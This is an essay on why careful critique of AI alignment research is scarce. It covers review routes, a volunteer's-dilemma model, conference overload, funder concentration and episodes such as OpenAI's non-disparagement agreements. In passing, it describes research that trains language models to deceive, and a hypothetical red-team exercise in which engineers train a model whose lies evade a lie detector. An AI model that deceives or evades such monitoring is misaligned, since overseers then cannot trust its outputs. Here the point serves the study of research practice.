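# Why careful criticism of alignment research is scarce, and proposals to pay for it, credit it and staff it

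## How alignment research is criticised today

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and how to tell when they do not. Some of it is mathematics about idealised agents. Some is experimental, such as training a language model to deceive and then testing ways of catching it. Much of it is written argument about how more capable systems might go wrong. Researchers work at AI companies, universities and charities, or alone on grants. They publish mainly preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal), company reports, forum posts, workshop papers and machine-learning conference papers.

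Many alignment researchers think the field produces too little careful criticism of its own work. Oliver Habryka (2023), in *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out...*, wrote that the wish for more of a review process had come up repeatedly in conversations over several years. Habryka runs LessWrong. Much of the field's discussion takes place there and on the linked Alignment Forum, without formal peer review. Researchers blame the shortage on the lack of pay, the social consequences of speaking out, or the prestige given to new results rather than to checking old ones. Others doubt that there is a shortage. To encourage criticism, funders and organisers have tried fees, prizes, career credit and salaried critics.

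### Who checks the work, and when

| Route | Expected critics | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Colleagues whom the authors ask, then any reader | Before posting, then at any time | The paper; criticism only if a reader publishes it |
| Company report | The company's own staff, sometimes invited outsiders | Mostly before release | The report, and outsiders' findings where they are free to publish them |
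| Forum post | Friends who read the draft, then members of the site | Before posting, then mostly in the first days | The post, its comments and its vote total, but not the comments on the draft |
| Workshop paper | A few volunteer reviewers | In the weeks before the workshop | The paper, and at some workshops the reviews |
| Conference paper | Reviewers whom the organisers assign, many of them authors of other submissions | Over several months, before the decision | The paper, and at some conferences, such as ICLR, the reviews |

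A single piece of work often takes several of these routes. Researchers may post a preprint and a forum summary on the same day, present the work at a workshop in the summer and publish it at a conference the following winter. Different people comment at each stage, and nobody is responsible for collecting their comments.

Only workshops and conferences require anyone to read a paper and respond in writing, and the process is slow. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers who replied to Habryka, considered about four months a good turnaround. Responses come faster on the forums, but nobody has to give one. According to the EA Forum's entry on the *AI Alignment Forum*, the site's founders wanted a place where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them. One commenter under Habryka's post complained that people read a new post within a couple of days or hardly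 at all.

### Critique and its neighbours

Critique here means a reasoned, specific assessment of what is wrong, weak or overstated in a piece of research. It can include a favourable assessment that identifies weak points, but not a downvote or a remark that a whole line of research looks hopeless.

A hypothetical paper helps to distinguish critique from four things that resemble it. Suppose a small team builds a lie detector for language models, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. The team reports that the detector catches 96 of 100 lies and concludes that companies could use it to monitor their products.

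**Private feedback** is criticism that an author receives before posting a paper. For example, a lead author might share a draft with six friends. One of them notices that every lie in the paper's test concerns geography, and the author softens a sentence in response. Such feedback may be excellent, but readers never learn of it.

The team then submits the paper to a conference for **peer review**, in which four researchers assess it before the organisers decide whether to publish it. The reviewers ask for a comparison with an older method, get it, and recommend acceptance.

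A student elsewhere repeats the experiment on the same model and catches 71 lies instead of 96. Repeating a study to see whether its result holds is called **replication**. The lower number casts doubt on the claim but doesn't show what went wrong.

A company that wants to use the detector gives two engineers two weeks to defeat it, and they train a model whose lies the detector misses. This is **red-teaming**, deliberately trying to break a claim, plan or method as an assigned task. The term more often refers to attacks on a deployed product, but here it means attacks on the research.

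Last, a researcher with no connection to the team publishes a four-page **critique** of the paper. She points out that the model lied only when the experimenters told it to, so the detector may be picking up the instruction and not the lie. The 96 per cent figure still holds for lies told on instruction, but the conclusion about monitoring products does not follow. She also describes an experiment that would settle the matter.

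The boundaries are loose, because a peer reviewer or a friend reading the draft could have made the same point about instructions. That would also have been a critique, but the paper's readers might never have seen it.

### What undersupply means

Critique is undersupplied when people write less of it than they would if they were rewarded for its value to everyone who uses it. Suppose the four pages on the lie detector would take a critic 20 hours to write and would save 300 readers half an hour each. Readers would save 150 hours in total, but none of that benefit would go to the critic. If she would write the pages for a third of that value but not for nothing, the field goes without a critique that would have saved far more time than it would have taken to write.

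One way to test whether careful criticism of alignment research is scarce would be to pay or credit critics roughly in line with the value readers get from their work. The test would show scarcity if it led to sound critiques that nobody would otherwise have written, and if readers judged them worth the resources used, including the research the critics put aside. The number of critiques can't show this by itself, because even a thousand a year might be too few, while ten might be plenty if few papers merit close reading.

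People often run this complaint together with three others that call for different remedies.

One complaint is that existing critiques of alignment research are poor. Informed judges could test this by checking a sample of published critiques against the work they discuss. If many of the critiques misread the work or miss its main fault, the complaint is right, and more critiques of the same kind would not help.

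Another complaint is that critique is ignored. This can be checked by looking at whether authors correct a paper after a sound objection appears, and whether later writers keep citing the claim as if nobody had answered it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, described a possible case in a reply to Adam Shimi in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021). Kokotajlo had published an objection to a well-known argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, but people still cited the argument with approval, and he wanted a third party to work out who was right. This is only one side of the dispute, so the example illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common the problem is.

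The remaining complaint is that critique exists but stays private, and the evidence for it is better, though informal. The person who asked *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* on LessWrong had noticed that drafts on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Many came from people who almost never wrote in public. Some only corrected typos, but a good number were substantial, and authors left many of those points out of the final text. In the replies, one respondent said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long. Another wanted to choose his critics and make his mistakes in private. Others said that people who represent an organisation avoid going on record with a passing thought. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Habryka's post that he gives feedback on papers to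 their authors and does not publish it.

A proper test would count the substantive objections in a sample of drafts and see how many reach the public in any form. If there were many objections but few became public, authors would be benefiting from criticism that readers mostly can't see, and readers couldn't tell which claims had withstood it. Access to the drafts was also uneven. The person who asked the question had got into a couple of important ones only by hearing of them by accident and requesting an invitation.

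### The volunteer reviews of 2021

In February 2021 Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. Their stated aim in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* was to learn what peer review for the field would look like. Shimi admitted that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post. The three planned to write some reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and turn the lessons into guidelines that an official process could adopt. Members of the LessWrong team supported the idea, but it remained a private venture.

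Shimi asked for suggestions, and five people replied, each offering at least one post of their own. Charlie Steiner offered one that had never received any feedback. John Wentworth listed five and asked for a real attempt to refute them, because he thought a post that survived should count as more solid. Five volunteers are weak evidence about authors in general, but these five plainly wanted more critique than they were getting.

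The first review covered Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Kokotajlo asked what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power but only the knowledge of 2020, and he wanted readers to judge how likely this was to be enough for AI that transforms the world. The reviewers objected that his argument mattered only if developers could plausibly get that much computing power soon.

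Kokotajlo replied in the discussion under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* that he neither assumed nor believed this. He had started from researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50 per cent chance that 12 orders of magnitude would suffice. He argued that a reader who raised that to 80 per cent had to put the extra 30 percentage points below 12 orders of magnitude, and some would naturally fall in the range developers might reach soon. Shimi conceded that he had misread a key sentence, but he still saw no reason why scenarios built around a trillionfold increase in compute should change anyone's mind about a millionfold one.

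Collman then made the objection precise with an example using two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The player then learns that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two chances in proportion would give 67 and 33 per cent, but the right answer is 50 and 50, because the second coin has no bearing on the first. In the same way, evidence that rules out the most demanding routes to advanced AI need not make the least demanding ones much more likely. Kokotajlo agreed that this kind of view made a fair amount of sense, but doubted that it applied here.

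The review contained a misreading, and it also led to an argument that was in neither the post nor the review. Nearly two years later, Kokotajlo was still unhappy about the misreading but endorsed a reward for the reviewers.

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, published in June 2021. He reviewed Abram Demski's research agenda on how an AI system could learn norms from human feedback when no single piece of that feedback can be fully trusted. Demski's main example was language learning. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach, and that Demski had not argued in the post that the properties he wanted were critical to safety. Neither a third review nor the guidelines seem to have followed.

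### The call of January 2023

Habryka issued the call through LessWrong's existing annual review. Each winter, members spend about two months nominating posts that are between one and two years old, reviewing them in public and voting on which have lasting value. LessWrong says the delay allows time for hype to fade and flaws to surface. Under the rules in *The 2021 Review Phase*, a post from 2021 needed at least one review to reach the final vote.

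Habryka had hesitated to set up anything official for alignment, partly for lack of time and partly because the field has no agreed methods, which makes it hard to write shared standards of quality. He suggested that people who wanted more review use the existing process as a test bed. Members had nominated 88 alignment posts, and he picked ten front-runners for in-depth review because other researchers might base new projects on them. Commenters immediately asked whether such reviews would be any good and whether the best-qualified people should spend their time on them.

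On 23 January, Raemon (2023), the LessWrong team member who awarded the prizes, reported in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* that nobody had yet written a particularly in-depth review during that phase. He highlighted the volunteers' review of Kokotajlo's post, which was then almost two years old. He agreed with Kokotajlo that the review had misdescribed the post's argument, but he valued its close attention to the details of the examples.

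*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 149 of the 452 nominated posts on all subjects had received at least one review by the end. Voters ranked Kokotajlo's post eighth and the volunteers' review of it, which members had nominated as a separate post, 144th. The count of 149 overstates how much critique there was. One prize-winner did not remember writing a review and, after a reminder, remembered it as closer to "a keyboard mash".

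Alignment researchers did take part the following year, often by reviewing their own posts. *First round of review prizes for this year* lists at least six awards for such self-reviews, including awards to Buck Shlegeris and Lee Sharkey. Self-reviews can be sound critique, but they do not provide the outside readers that Habryka's call was meant to find.

LessWrong still holds the review each year. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts they wrote in 2024, and 196 of the nominated posts received at least one review and a positive vote. Ninety-four people wrote the reviews. The closest thing to the separate process Habryka had in mind is a planned journal for the field, which its founders describe in *An Alignment Journal* as still in its incubation phase.

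## The case that critique is scarce because it is unpaid

Several alignment researchers explain the shortage of critique with a standard argument from economics. A careful critique takes days to write and benefits everyone who relies on the paper, but the writer gets little of that benefit, so people write too few critiques.

In economics, a **public good** is something everyone can use, whether or not they helped pay for it. Street lighting is an example, since each resident is tempted to let the neighbours pay. The founders of a planned alignment journal apply the idea to peer review. *An Alignment Journal* describes peer review as "under-supplied because individual reviewers are poorly incentivized", and the founders intend to pay reviewers.

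Sebastian Farquhar had made much the same case in his 2023 reply to Habryka: "Giving careful feedback is also effortful so I'd expect it to be undersupplied." He thought authors also ask for less criticism from people with a different outlook than would be good for the field, because it is "uncomfortable to get and effortful to integrate". Farquhar was answering a view he had heard from others, that alignment researchers already get plenty of comments from colleagues and on the Alignment Forum. He worried that researchers would form cliques that are pleased with their own work and ignore everyone else's objections.

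The two shortages have the same cause. An author who invites hard criticism endures the discomfort and does the rewriting, while readers get most of the benefit of a sounder paper. But the shortages need different remedies, because paying the critic doesn't make the author want the criticism.

Farquhar wrote that he would "expect" a shortage of critiques, inferring it from people's incentives. The inference depends on how much effort a critique takes, how widely its benefit spreads and how little of that benefit goes to the critic. Neither Farquhar nor the journal's founders counted missing critiques.

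### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann proposed a simple model of this kind of situation, called the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It* describes the rules. Every member of a group decides at the same time whether to take on a burdensome job. One volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, and only those who volunteer bear the burden.

Suppose that 20 research teams plan to build on the lie detector from the previous section, and that each would waste 50 hours before discovering that it picks up the experimenters' instruction rather than the lie. Any of them could write the critique in 20 hours. A team that knew nobody else would write it should do so, because it would save a net 30 hours. But it would save all 50 hours if another team wrote it.

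Suppose a critique benefits each reader by b, its writer gives up c to write it, and n readers are able to write it. Suppose also that the readers are all alike and cannot agree in advance who will write, so each stays silent with the same probability, q.

- A reader who writes gets b − c for certain.
- A reader who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others stay silent too. The chance of that is q^(n−1), so silence is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.
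- In equilibrium the two must be equal. If writing paid better, everyone would write, and if silence paid better, nobody would.
- Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n readers stay silent is q^n, which is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

In the example c/b is 20/50, or 0.4. The formula then gives these results:

| Able readers | Chance that a given reader writes | Chance that nobody writes | Average number of critiques |
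|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 38% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 40% | 0.9 |

The more readers a paper has, the more likely it is that nobody writes a critique, because each reader's willingness to write one falls faster than the number of readers grows. Readers who don't coordinate may also duplicate work, and with 20 readers there is a 24 per cent chance that two or more write the same critique.

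People do not follow the formula closely. When experimenters had groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100 people play the volunteer's dilemma for money, volunteering did not fall steadily as the groups grew. Real readers also differ from one another, which can help. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) examines groups with unequal members. If everybody knows that one team works fastest or has the most at stake, the others can leave the critique to that team, and that team can expect them to do so.

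Readers of a forum post also don't have to decide at the same moment whether to object, so each can wait to see whether somebody else does. But if readers move on as quickly as Habryka's commenter complained, few people will still be reading by the time it is clear that nobody has objected.

### When no single reader gains enough

Even in the worst row of the table, three in five papers get a critique, so the shortage is not severe. It becomes severe only when writing a critique takes more effort than it is worth to any one reader.

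In the previous section's example, a critique takes 20 hours to write and would save each of 300 readers half an hour. Even a reader who was certain that nobody else would write it would lose 19.5 hours by doing so. Nobody therefore writes it, and a larger audience doesn't change that. With 30,000 readers, the field would miss out on 15,000 hours of savings because nobody did 20 hours of work. Yet four minutes from each of the original 300 readers would make up for the writer's 20 hours, if there were a way to collect them.

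The argument therefore predicts that critics most neglect work that many people skim and nobody relies on heavily, and that they neglect a method much less when several teams are about to build on it. Nobody has measured how much alignment research falls into each group, and the size of the shortage depends largely on that split.

Readers with a lot at stake may also check a paper and tell nobody what they find. The company that gave two engineers two weeks to defeat the lie detector learned what it needed from the exercise, and publishing the result would take more time and mostly help others. The public-good problem can therefore arise even after somebody has found a fault, when they decide whether to publish it.

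### What critics get besides money

Critics also benefit from their own work. Critiquing a paper is a good way to learn a subject, some people enjoy it, and a successful critique of a well-known result can make the critic's reputation. The model subtracts the value of these rewards from the hours a critique takes. If they are worth 12 hours to each of the 20 teams, the net burden falls from 20 hours to 8, and the chance that nobody writes the critique falls from 38 to 15 per cent. If they are worth more than 20 hours, a critic will write whether or not anybody else benefits.

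Interest in the subject seems to matter a great deal. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the journal's founders call it "a very powerful driver of useful reviews" and a major advantage of forums and social media. They plan to announce submissions publicly so that researchers can offer to review them. They also list as a risk that their fees may weaken the motives of people who would have reviewed without pay.

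Unpaid critics have challenged prominent papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collected examples from machine learning. In 2022 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave an outstanding paper award to a paper on a way of condensing training data that was supposed to protect privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove. A year later Francesco Orabona, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, argued that the main contribution of another outstanding paper had been known for eight years.

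Another example comes from work on training language models with human feedback. In a 2020 paper, OpenAI researchers used a formula for how far a model's outputs shift when it writes several answers and a scoring system picks the best. Other researchers relied on the formula to study what happens when a model is pushed too hard towards a high score. Papers showing that the formula was a loose upper bound, not an exact value, did not appear until 2024 and 2025. As far as Schaeffer and his co-authors knew, nobody had checked whether the correction changed the earlier findings.

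These targets were prizewinners or foundations for later work, and critics have the most reputation to gain from criticising such papers. A list of published critiques also leaves out the papers that nobody criticised. The journal's founders think that preprints, company reports and forum posts often lack deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". So popularity helps a paper get scrutiny, but the scrutiny can take years, as it did for the human-feedback formula.

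Even a well-placed critic may see no reason to write up a finding. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, had beaten a standard one only after the new optimiser's inventors tuned the standard one badly. The researcher said publicly that the field would not value a paper about this, and documented it only on Twitter.

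The premise about effort also needs qualifying, because some errors are easy to spot. A friend reading the lie-detector draft could see within minutes that every lie concerned geography. The organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, used software to find references to papers that do not exist, though ICLR (2026) reported so many false alarms that at least three people had to check each flagged submission.

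AI is also reducing the work that harder checks take. The journal's founders mention a commercial service, Refine.ink, that produces a report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50. In July 2026 the editors of the machine-learning journal TMLR announced on its blog that every submission would get one AI-generated review of its soundness alongside the human ones. If such tools cut the work on the lie-detector critique from 20 hours to two, the chance that all 20 teams stay silent would drop to about 3 per cent. The 300 casual readers would still write nothing, since two hours is more than the half-hour each would save.

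### Why conferences do not fill the gap

If readers stay silent because each is waiting for another to criticise a paper, somebody could assign the job. Conference organisers do this. For ICLR's 2026 meeting, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. Schaeffer and colleagues describe conference reviewers as "uncompensated volunteers or conscripts", because authors must often review other people's papers when they submit their own. ICML's 2026 rules required this of anyone with four or more submissions and no exemption.

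The number of papers has outgrown the supply of people fit to judge them, even though conscripting reviewers ought to suit a public good, much as taxes pay for street lights. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICML rose from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML statistics*) to 24,661 in 2026 (ICML, 2026). ICLR went from 19,525 for its 2026 meeting to about 60,000 for 2027, a figure Hiemstra (2026) gave in a social media post.

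Reviewer numbers have not kept up with submissions at ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles papers for conferences on language technology. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that submissions rose by 62 per cent between the January and May 2026 rounds, while the number of reviewers rose by 23 per cent. The number of qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, went from 1,415 to 1,424. The organisers responded by giving submitting authors more compulsory work.

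Reviewer overload also makes itself worse. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that erratic scores give authors a reason to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. The extra papers add to reviewers' workload and make scores even more erratic. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, calls this the "review death spiral" and adds that AI has made papers much easier to produce. She says TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

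Conference organisers have begun to limit submissions. ICLR's chairs found that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review in return. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. Other fields are also short of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 1 December 2026) describes how a journal rejected a paper on bioinformatics software unread because the journal had more submissions than it could review.

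Reviewers have little time for careful work. The 2026 review period at NeurIPS ran for four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, and reviewers also had their own jobs to do. At ICLR, each reviewer wrote about four reviews on average. Four critiques like the one of the lie detector would take 80 hours, or two full working weeks without pay. Schaeffer and colleagues say that, in their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the several weeks reviewers get.

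Organisers can compel people to file a review, but they have trouble compelling them to think hard about the paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 submissions because 506 conscripted reviewers had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then criticised the paper or said nothing in its favour in private discussion with the area chair. Penalties catch reviewers who break the rules or neglect the job outright, but those who submit a punctual, polite and shallow review run little risk.

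Alignment papers have a further difficulty because few of the conscripted reviewers know the subject. Farquhar gave this as one reason alignment researchers avoid conferences, saying that reviewers complain about things that are beside the point. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledged that their existing pool of reviewers may not be qualified to handle new topics. The alignment journal's founders say conferences also favour short-term gains in what AI systems can do over conceptual understanding, and often have no place for work that goes beyond conventional computer science. An essay on how a future system might deceive its makers, for example, has no benchmark score to improve, and many such essays never reach a conference.

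Critique is therefore scarce partly because few people are qualified to write it, and money cannot quickly produce more of them. In the short run, if a fee persuades an alignment researcher to spend 20 hours on a critique, most of those hours come from their other work. The journal's founders think researchers could reasonably spend between zero and a quarter of their working hours on review, but they would not want full-time reviewers who had given up research.

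## The case that critics stay silent because speaking is costly

Many people in and around alignment research think critics keep sound objections private because they fear losing a friend, a grant or a job. Most of the evidence for this view comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing good using evidence and reasoning, whose donors and members built much of alignment research. A fee can make up for the 20 hours a critique takes to write, but it does much less for a critic who has these fears.

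### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

Ozzie Gooen, who works on ways of evaluating projects aimed at the long-term future, examined discomfort with criticizing others in the effective altruism movement, group by group, in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* (2023). He drew on anecdotes, introspection and management books, and wanted to explore the problem without arguing over how severe it is.

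Gooen began with criticism among peers. When the charity evaluator GiveWell started assessing global poverty charities, its staff were not friends with the people who ran them, whereas the people best placed to judge an organisation working on long-term risks usually go to the same conferences as its staff. Gooen saw little public evaluation of these organisations, with a partial exception for AI safety, where he found many candid discussions of strategies and research directions. His account therefore fits criticism of organisations better than criticism of papers, though the two overlap where a small organisation pursues a single research idea.

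Grantees seemed especially nervous about funders, who are few and tend to agree with one another. Upsetting one funder can feel like being banned for life from senior posts in the movement. Gooen was nervous about funders even though he had done funding work himself and knew many of them personally.

Funders stay quiet too. Gooen had very rarely seen one publicly say anything bad about an organisation, and attributed this to the fact that criticising a weaker party looks like "punching down". Funders mostly show disapproval by declining to fund, so outsiders learn very little. One commenter thought that discomfort played no part, and that a manager who can dismiss an employee simply gains nothing by criticising the employee in public. Gooen replied that many managers can't easily dismiss people. The commenter's explanation seems at least as good as Gooen's for funders, because a funder that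 has turned down a weak proposal already has what it wanted, and publishing the reasons would mostly help other people.

Gooen did name one fund that published its reasoning, the Long-Term Future Fund. It announced its closure in August 2026.

### What a small chance of resentment costs

Gooen asked whether an employee's honest critique is worth a roughly 3 per cent chance that management will resent it. He chose the figure as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The other numbers below are also invented, to show how much a small risk can matter.

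Suppose a critic of the lie detector depends on a funder who admires the team that built it. If the funder comes to resent her, she will lose 900 hours, about half a working year, finding another position. With a 3 per cent chance of this happening, she loses 27 hours on average. Including the 20 hours of writing, the total is 47 hours.

In the volunteer's dilemma with 20 teams, each of which stands to save 50 hours, the risk of resentment changes the result as follows:

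| Hours lost if resentment follows | Average cost at a 3% risk | Total burden, including writing | Chance that nobody writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 hours | 20 hours | 38% |
| 300 | 9 hours | 29 hours | 56% |
| 600 | 18 hours | 38 hours | 75% |
| 900 | 27 hours | 47 hours | 94% |
| 1,000 or more | 30 hours or more | 50 hours or more | 100% |

The risk also adds up over repeated critiques. If each critique had an independent 3 per cent chance of making an enemy, someone who wrote one every month for two years would have a 52 per cent chance of making at least one enemy.

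Critics can't easily learn from experience how likely retaliation is. As Gooen pointed out, a manager can hide a dislike and act on it later. A rejected grant application looks the same whether the funder bore a grudge or preferred another project. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, has written that most guesses about why it turned someone down were wrong. If so, some critics are afraid of retaliation that never happened.

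### How few funders and employers there are

The loss also depends on where else a critic could get funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million (72%) | $1 billion (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million (13%) |
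| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $200 million (11%) |
| Macroscopic | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million (6%) | $64 million (3%) |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million (6%) | $138 million (7%) |

Many of these figures are estimates, some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the totals include policy work and training as well as research. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For this list, that number is 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

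Even three is too high a count, because the same donors back several funds. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying for the rest. Moskovitz and Tallinn also support Lightcone Commons, a new fund announced by LessWrong's Oliver Habryka, one of its grant evaluators.

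Some evaluators also choose to remain anonymous, including three of the twelve people who assessed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

Funders sometimes act on what people say in public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, the researcher who had asked the volunteer reviewers of 2021 to try to refute his posts. The fund said it had learned of public statements by him that were contrary to its values. Manifund does not connect the decision with criticism of anyone's research, but a cautious applicant might still take the withdrawal as a reason to say less.

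A grantee with several backers has more freedom to criticise any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and a university research centre among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025, along with a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, expected to be the second-largest funder in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A researcher who wants to criticise an AI company may therefore find that some of their funding comes from the industry too, and the same problem of independence arises when companies pay outsiders to criticise them. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies, but it doesn't accept unsolicited requests.

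Employment is harder to measure. In September 2025, an estimated 620 people worked full-time on technical safety at 68 organisations. About one in seven of these people worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. The estimate leaves out many people, particularly academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. Habryka has estimated that more than half of the field's talent is at the leading AI companies, but his figure can't be checked because he weighted people by ability.

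The best evidence for 2026 is an automated classification that found 999 AI safety papers among those accepted that year at ICLR and ICML. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Most researchers who publish safety papers at these conferences probably have little to fear from alignment funders. But the conferences publish very little on some of the field's own topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019, only nine concern AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers on such topics probably depend more on specialist funders, and they are also the best qualified to criticise one another.

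### When silence was in the contract

Some staff at AI companies faced an explicit penalty for criticism. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose post on computing power the volunteers had reviewed in 2021, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which is far more than any loss in the calculation above. The agreement also gave OpenAI a written right to impose that loss, whereas the risk of resentment was vague.

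Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises unless the company had made a matching one. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and to support a culture of open criticism. Several signed anonymously. Anthropic acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

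These agreements could suppress criticism of a company's research as well as its conduct, since a former employee could hardly call a safety paper misleading without disparaging the company. They do not explain why people who never worked there stay silent. Current employees also face restrictions that do not depend on a special contract. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened limits on what staff could publish and post online from about 2022, as they began to sell products.

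### The paper that senior colleagues wanted to stop

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the usual ways of studying threats to humanity's survival were not yet adequate and might even increase the danger. The paper is about existential risk research in general, a field that shares many funders and institutions with alignment research.

In a 2021 forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Carla Zoe Cremer described the pressure she and Luke Kemp had faced over their paper. They had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical. The published text was version 28. She wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Some reviewers engaged carefully with the argument. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they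 feared offending important funders. Those who tried to prevent publication were often senior scholars, who said in private that criticising central figures in EA could cost people their funding.

Other people thanked Cremer and Kemp privately but asked not to be named. The two had considered publishing anonymously and decided against it.

Funders answered quickly. Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, apologised to the authors for what they had been through and offered to help fund detailed critical work. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that raising such criticisms would not count against them or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter said whoever had warned them about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said the organisation was interested in paying for critiques of ideas popular in the movement.

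A commenter called Rubi thought the paper was "poorly argued" because it covered too much and ignored obvious replies, such as the case for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. That might account for much of the hostility. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to set out open questions, and that nobody expected other work in the field to answer every possible objection.

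Rubi's question about the threat matters most here, and Cremer's post partly answers it. She wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. One of the two later said in the discussion that they had pressed the worried scholars for evidence and found the scholars' arguments unconvincing, and that dealings with Open Philanthropy staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. The case is therefore good evidence that people were afraid, but weak evidence that funders punish critics.

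The fear still had effects. The senior scholars worried about losing funding for themselves or their institutions, and they would have received no credit if the paper had succeeded. A critic willing to take a risk can still face opposition from colleagues who would share the losses. A funder's promise not to retaliate helps only if those colleagues believe it.

### Two anonymous critics

In 2023 two people published on the EA Forum under the pseudonym Omega. They would have liked to sign their names but thought it professionally unwise. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical background. They set out to assess AI safety organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had undergone little outside evaluation. They said that criticism of these organisations circulated privately, so newcomers chose employers by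 their prominence.

Their first assessment, in March, was of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received about $21 million. They argued that its output was underwhelming for the money, that it had too few senior machine-learning researchers, and that it was too close to its main funder. In an early project, Redwood had tried and failed to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting hurt. The critics thought Redwood could have foreseen this failure, since hundreds of researchers had already failed at similar problems.

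Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that one could say the same of any ambitious project after it had failed. He also rated Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, as equal to research scientists at a top university. Some contributors thought more highly of Shlegeris as a result, and the pair revised the passage about the failed project. Overall, Omega was happy with the response.

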